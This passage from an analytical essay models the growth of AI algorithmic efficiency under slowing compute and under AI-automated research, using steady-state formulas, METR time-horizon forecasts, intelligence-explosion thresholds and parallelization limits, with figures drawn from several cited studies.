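The steady-state formula is most useful when research inputs stop growing as they have. Chips or electricity may become too scarce for experiment compute to keep growing 3.7-fold a year, and AI systems may take over the work of human researchers. In the model, a compute shortage lowers the steady rate of progress, while using AI systems as researchers raises it and, under some parameter values, eliminates the steady state.

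### If compute growth halves

With the figures from company data, r is 0.955, s is 0.67, and software efficiency triples each year. Suppose the growth of experiment compute falls from 1.30 to 0.65 a year while research staff keeps growing at 0.85. Then

g_A = 0.955 × (0.33 × 0.85 + 0.67 × 0.65) = 0.68

If compute growth slows, the model predicts that efficiency doubles each year. Other pairs of r and s fit the same history but predict different rates. With s at 0.4 and r at 1.07, efficiency grows 2.3-fold a year, and with s at 1 and r at 0.85, it grows 1.7-fold. The prediction also depends on why compute slows, because a shortage of chips affects only compute, while a shortage of money would probably slow hiring as well. If both inputs grow at half their old rates, efficiency grows 1.7-fold a year whatever the compute share, s.

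Efficiency growth would take time to slow. Two years after the change, efficiency would still grow 2.1-fold a year if λ is 1, and 2.5-fold if λ is 0.25.

Training runs would also grow more slowly. If training compute follows the same path as experiment compute, effective compute would grow 3.8-fold a year instead of 11-fold.

### From compute to the length of tasks

Whitfill and colleagues use the same reasoning to forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that AI systems complete half the time. They assume that the time horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute, and that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. If a 1 percent rise in training compute lengthens the horizon by γ percent, then

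g_Y = γ · (g_training + g_A)

In the steady state, g_A is r times the growth of experiment compute. If training and experiment compute both grow at the same rate g, the equation becomes

g_Y = γ · (1 + r) · g

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon, provided γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ has been constant because compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Newer data weaken that premise. Tadepalli reports that on METR's updated set of tasks, the horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period but every 131 days since 2023. Unless compute growth sped up by the same proportion, the ratio between the two growth rates has changed.

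Whitfill and colleagues also checked γ directly, using two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods, which holds A fixed. Plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should then give straight lines with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. Llama's developer trained every model size on the same text, so the ratio of text to network size varied. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95 percent.

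The check has only 30 data points, and the Qwen horizons are inferred from benchmark scores. The lines also flatten somewhat at the top. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the result decisive. The check also can't test whether r is right, because it covers only the effect of compute when algorithms stay the same.

The estimated slope is 0.454, so ten times the training compute lengthens the horizon 2.8-fold. This gives another way to measure software efficiency:

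g_A = g_Y/γ − g_training

A seven-month doubling time is a continuous growth rate of 1.19 a year, which requires effective compute to grow at about 2.6 a year. Subtracting the growth of training compute leaves 1.265, or an estimated 3.5-fold improvement in efficiency each year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold. Unlike the older estimates for language models, this one includes post-training, but it relies on a slope from only two model families.

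The separate estimates agree fairly well. With γ at 0.454, r at 0.95 and compute growing at 1.2 a year, the horizon should double about every 7.8 months, close to the seven months METR originally measured.

### How long would the delays be?

Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast on OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in the press, and extend it beyond 2030 at the 2029–2030 growth rate. They assume that the amount of computation a dollar buys keeps growing at its historical rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its past pace until 2028 and then slows.

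AI systems would then reach 50 percent reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the doubling time goes from seven months to 14, a milestone two doublings away arrives 14 months late, and one six doublings away arrives 42 months late.

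A variant of the model in which γ falls as compute grows fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better. In this variant, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven. But if the faster trend since 2023 lasts until compute slows, fewer doublings will remain and the delays will be shorter.

An appendix adds staff as a second research input, which changes the equation to

g_Y = γ · [(1 + r·s) · g + r · (1−s) · g_L]

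This version gives the 45 percent slowdown mentioned earlier when compute growth halves, but it uses 0.67 as the exponent on labour instead of compute. The table shows the calculation both ways, with r at 0.95 and compute initially growing at 1.2 a year.

| Yearly growth of staff | Slowdown with 0.67 on labour | Slowdown with 0.67 on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 42% | 47% |
| 2.3× | 37% | 44% |

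Placing the exponent correctly makes the slowdown slightly worse. In all of these cases, continued hiring does little to offset slower compute growth, partly because it doesn't enlarge training runs.

Companies could temporarily offset part of a compute slowdown by moving compute from experiments to training. The proportionality result assumes that both grow at the same rate, but training has room to grow faster because final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Suppose total compute growth halves to 0.65 a year and the company keeps enlarging its training runs at 1.30. After two years, training takes 37 percent of the total, and experiment compute has grown at 0.47 a year. In the compute-only model, this cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 31 percent instead of 50 percent. The shift would have to stop in the fourth year, when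 training runs would need all of the company's compute.

### When AI systems supply the labour

Whitfill and colleagues treat compute as the only research input, and so deliberately rule out the possibility that AI researchers speed up progress. To include it, suppose AI systems do all the research labour and their output is proportional to A · K, where K is the inference compute they run on. Doubling K doubles the number of AI researchers, and doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research.

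Labour then grows at g_A + g_K. Putting this into the steady-state formula gives

g_A = r · [(1−s) · (g_A + g_K) + s · g_E]

Since g_A now appears on both sides, it has to be collected on the left:

g_A = r · [(1−s) · g_K + s · g_E] / [1 − r · (1−s)]

This holds as long as r · (1−s), which measures the strength of the feedback, is below 1. A 1 percent rise in A adds 1 percent to AI labour, which adds 1−s percent to research effort and eventually r · (1−s) percent to A. With the company figures, the product is 0.32, so each gain produces a further gain about a third as large.

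If inference and experiment compute both grow at 1.30 a year, the numerator is 1.24 and the denominator is 0.68, so the steady rate is 1.81, or about sixfold a year. This is twice the yearly factor under human researchers. OpenAI has recently expanded its inference compute for research much faster than 1.30 a year, but inference compute cannot outgrow the total supply of chips for long. If AI labour and experiments are poor substitutes for each other, experiment compute eventually limits progress, and efficiency grows only about 3.5-fold a year.

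With no growth in compute, the numerator is zero and progress gradually slows toward zero, at a pace that depends on λ. If compute stops growing when A is rising sixfold a year, then three years later A grows 1.4-fold a year if λ is 1 and 2.5-fold a year if λ is 0.25.

Automation would probably also cause a sudden jump in the amount of labour. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) describes a scenario in which each researcher is replaced by 30 AI systems that are equally capable but think 30 times as fast, which multiplies labour by 900. In the steady-state model, such a jump has no lasting effect on the growth rate, but it would eventually make algorithms about 23 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, equal to almost three years of progress at the old rate.

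### Where the steady state disappears

As r · (1−s) approaches 1, the predicted rate rises without limit. If this product exceeds 1, each gain in A produces a larger one, and growth accelerates even if compute is fixed.

Using the company figures, if efficiency has tripled each year, the product is above 1 only when the compute share is below about 0.16, which is lower than the share under any interpretation of OpenAI's budget. If efficiency has instead grown tenfold a year, as some recent estimates suggest, a share below about 0.53 is enough. The next table assumes that K and E both grow at 1.30 a year, and takes r from the historical growth rates in each case.

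| Past growth of A | s | r | r · (1−s) | Growth of A with AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× a year | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 1.7× a year |
| 3× a year | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 6× a year |
| 3× a year | 0.40 | 1.07 | 0.64 | about 50× a year |
| 3× a year | 0.10 | 1.23 | 1.10 | no steady rate |
| 10× a year | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.66 | about 2,000× a year |
| 10× a year | 0.40 | 2.24 | 1.34 | no steady rate |

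The result of 2,000-fold a year is steady only mathematically, because the formula assumes that AI researchers benefit from each improvement at once. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, and at 2,000-fold a year, A would rise almost sevenfold during a three-month run.

Much of the literature leaves out experiment compute, which sets s to 0 and puts the threshold at r = 1. Chan and colleagues do this, and they average the exponents that Ho and Whitfill estimated from paper counts to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of A takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

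With the same exponents, a compute share above 0.28 would turn this acceleration into a slowdown. Even that cutoff is too high, because using paper counts attributes to labour the progress that came from growing experiment compute. In the company data, the growth of A divided by the growth of labour alone is 1.29, whereas r · (1−s) is 0.32.

### A more favourable estimate

Forethought estimates the strength of the feedback at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. This parameter already includes the labour exponent, so it corresponds to r · (1−s) rather than r. Forethought starts from the vision data and makes adjustments, several of which are largely guesswork.

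| Adjustment | Strength of feedback |
|---|---|
| Efficiency growth in vision divided by growth in researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI researchers | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Larger computers no longer open up new, easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

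Forethought's reduction for experiment compute, from 4 to 3, looks small. Elsewhere, Forethought gives labour and compute equal exponents of 0.5. If the two had grown equally fast, half of the measured progress would be due to compute, and removing its growth should cut the estimate from 4 to 2. With the other steps unchanged, the final figure would be 0.8. Forethought defends the smaller reduction by arguing that the number of experiments near the size of a frontier training run has not risen, because training runs have grown too.

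The reduction for the scale of computers may be too large. It multiplies the estimate by 9/16, the ratio of two doubling times measured in vision (nine months and 16 months). As discussed above, differences in tuning could explain much of that gap. Without this reduction, the final estimate would be 2.1, so reasonable changes to the adjustments can put it above or below 1.

In the short run, crossing the threshold matters less than one might expect. Forethought's central values make each doubling of A only about 3 percent shorter than the last. Most of the speed comes from the initial jump in labour, which makes software progress eight times as fast and cuts its doubling time from three months to 11 days. At that pace, a thousandfold gain takes a little over three months if the feedback strength is 1.2, and just under five months if it is 0.8. (This ignores the limits to how efficient software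 can become.)

Forethought does include such limits, and places them between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first fully automated research. With compute held constant, it estimates about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

### How strong is the feedback today?

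These calculations assume that AI does all the research labour. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether current systems, which only assist with research, already help enough to make progress self-sustaining. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, the increase in research effort from one more point of AI capability, and the increase in capability from better algorithms. The product must exceed 1 for progress to be self-sustaining.

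The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining many benchmarks into one score. The score rises about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows 2.7-fold (an increase of 1 in its natural logarithm). If the return to research is 1, self-sustaining acceleration requires each one-point gain to raise research effort by about 15 percent (1/6.5).

They estimate the actual effect by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They use the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff for the productivity gain. If the whole gain came over those 16 points, each point added about 9 percent and the product is 0.56, so the feedback would be a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

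Even this is probably too high. The fourfold figure is doubtful, as noted earlier. If it is correct, a labour exponent of 0.33 means that research effort would rise by only 58 percent, or about 3 percent per point.

Two other uncertainties could bring the threshold closer. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and research effort threefold, the return to research is 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point. The effect per point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 17 percent, enough to pass the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the effect per point is rising.

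They also suggest calculating the effect from spending. Older studies of the trade-off between training and inference compute imply that one capability point is equivalent to 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. Under the cost-share argument, the effect on research effort is this percentage times inference compute's share of the research budget. A 15 percent effect would require a share of at least one half, and nobody outside the companies knows the current share. The companies could calculate the share from their own accounts, which makes it easier to track than survey measures of productivity.

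### More copies or better researchers?

Treating AI labour as A · K implies that enough copies of a weak system can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

The objection does not always make acceleration less likely. Chan and colleagues point out that if mediocre researchers cannot replace a brilliant one, a gain in quality may be worth more than a proportional gain in numbers. The estimate that one capability point is worth 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers also suggests this. At 6.5 points per unit of ln A, a 1 percent rise in A is worth 1 to 2 percent more AI labour. With A · K, it is worth 1 percent, the bottom of that range.

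At the top of the range, the feedback is twice as strong. With the company figures, the steady rate rises from sixfold a year to about 29-fold, and a steady state requires a compute share above 0.51 instead of 0.16. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, even a share of 0.67 is too low to prevent acceleration. The value of a smarter AI researcher compared with an additional one therefore matters as much as the compute share, but there is less evidence on it.

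Tadepalli's own model divides research into many tasks, all of which are necessary. AI progress can make AI systems more productive at the research tasks they already do (efficiency) or let them take on new ones (capability). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute has to be spread over more and more tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both to improve fast enough.

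Tadepalli measures capability by combining the growth of METR's time horizon with the distribution of task lengths. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. He finds a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both have to exceed 1. Both exceed 1 in 49 percent of simulations that draw the inputs from their plausible ranges, though he warns against reading this as a probability. Efficiency has the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations.

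The 1.07 comes from dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 by growth in research staff of 0.86. Tadepalli says his model leaves out bottlenecks in experiment compute. If experiment compute counts as an input with an exponent of 0.67, the same efficiency growth gives a feedback strength of only 0.26. His result is best read as an estimate of what AI labour could do if experiment compute were not a constraint.

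### Limits to working in parallel

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's inference compute could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's systems. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. A constant λ puts no limit on how much such a workforce could speed up discovery.

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that there must be a limit. Many computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results.

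Trammell proposes that the scarcer of two things limits effective research: the raw inputs, or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide up the work and combine the results. An example is software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Written as a change to the law of motion, with P for the amount of research effort that current tools can absorb at once, this becomes

dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · min(R, P)^λ

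As long as P is larger than R, nothing changes. If AI labour makes R grow faster than P, P eventually determines the rate of progress. Where the standard model predicts an explosion, Trammell distinguishes three outcomes. The explosion is unchanged if P keeps up with research effort. It is slower if P falls behind research effort but still outpaces the technology. If P improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

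The limit could also matter when the standard model predicts steady growth. When A grows sixfold a year with AI labour, research effort grows at 1.90 a year, or 6.7-fold, and P would have to grow as fast. If P grew at only 1.15 a year, the rate at which research effort has grown with human researchers, the steady rate would return to 1.10, so efficiency would again triple each year and automation would have produced only a one-time gain.

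Trammell thinks a shortage of inputs has usually been the tighter limit, so history is weak evidence about how fast P can grow. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records directly. That could suddenly raise P a great deal, but it would not be evidence that P keeps rising quickly afterwards. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in the same time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the number of agents that can work usefully at once.
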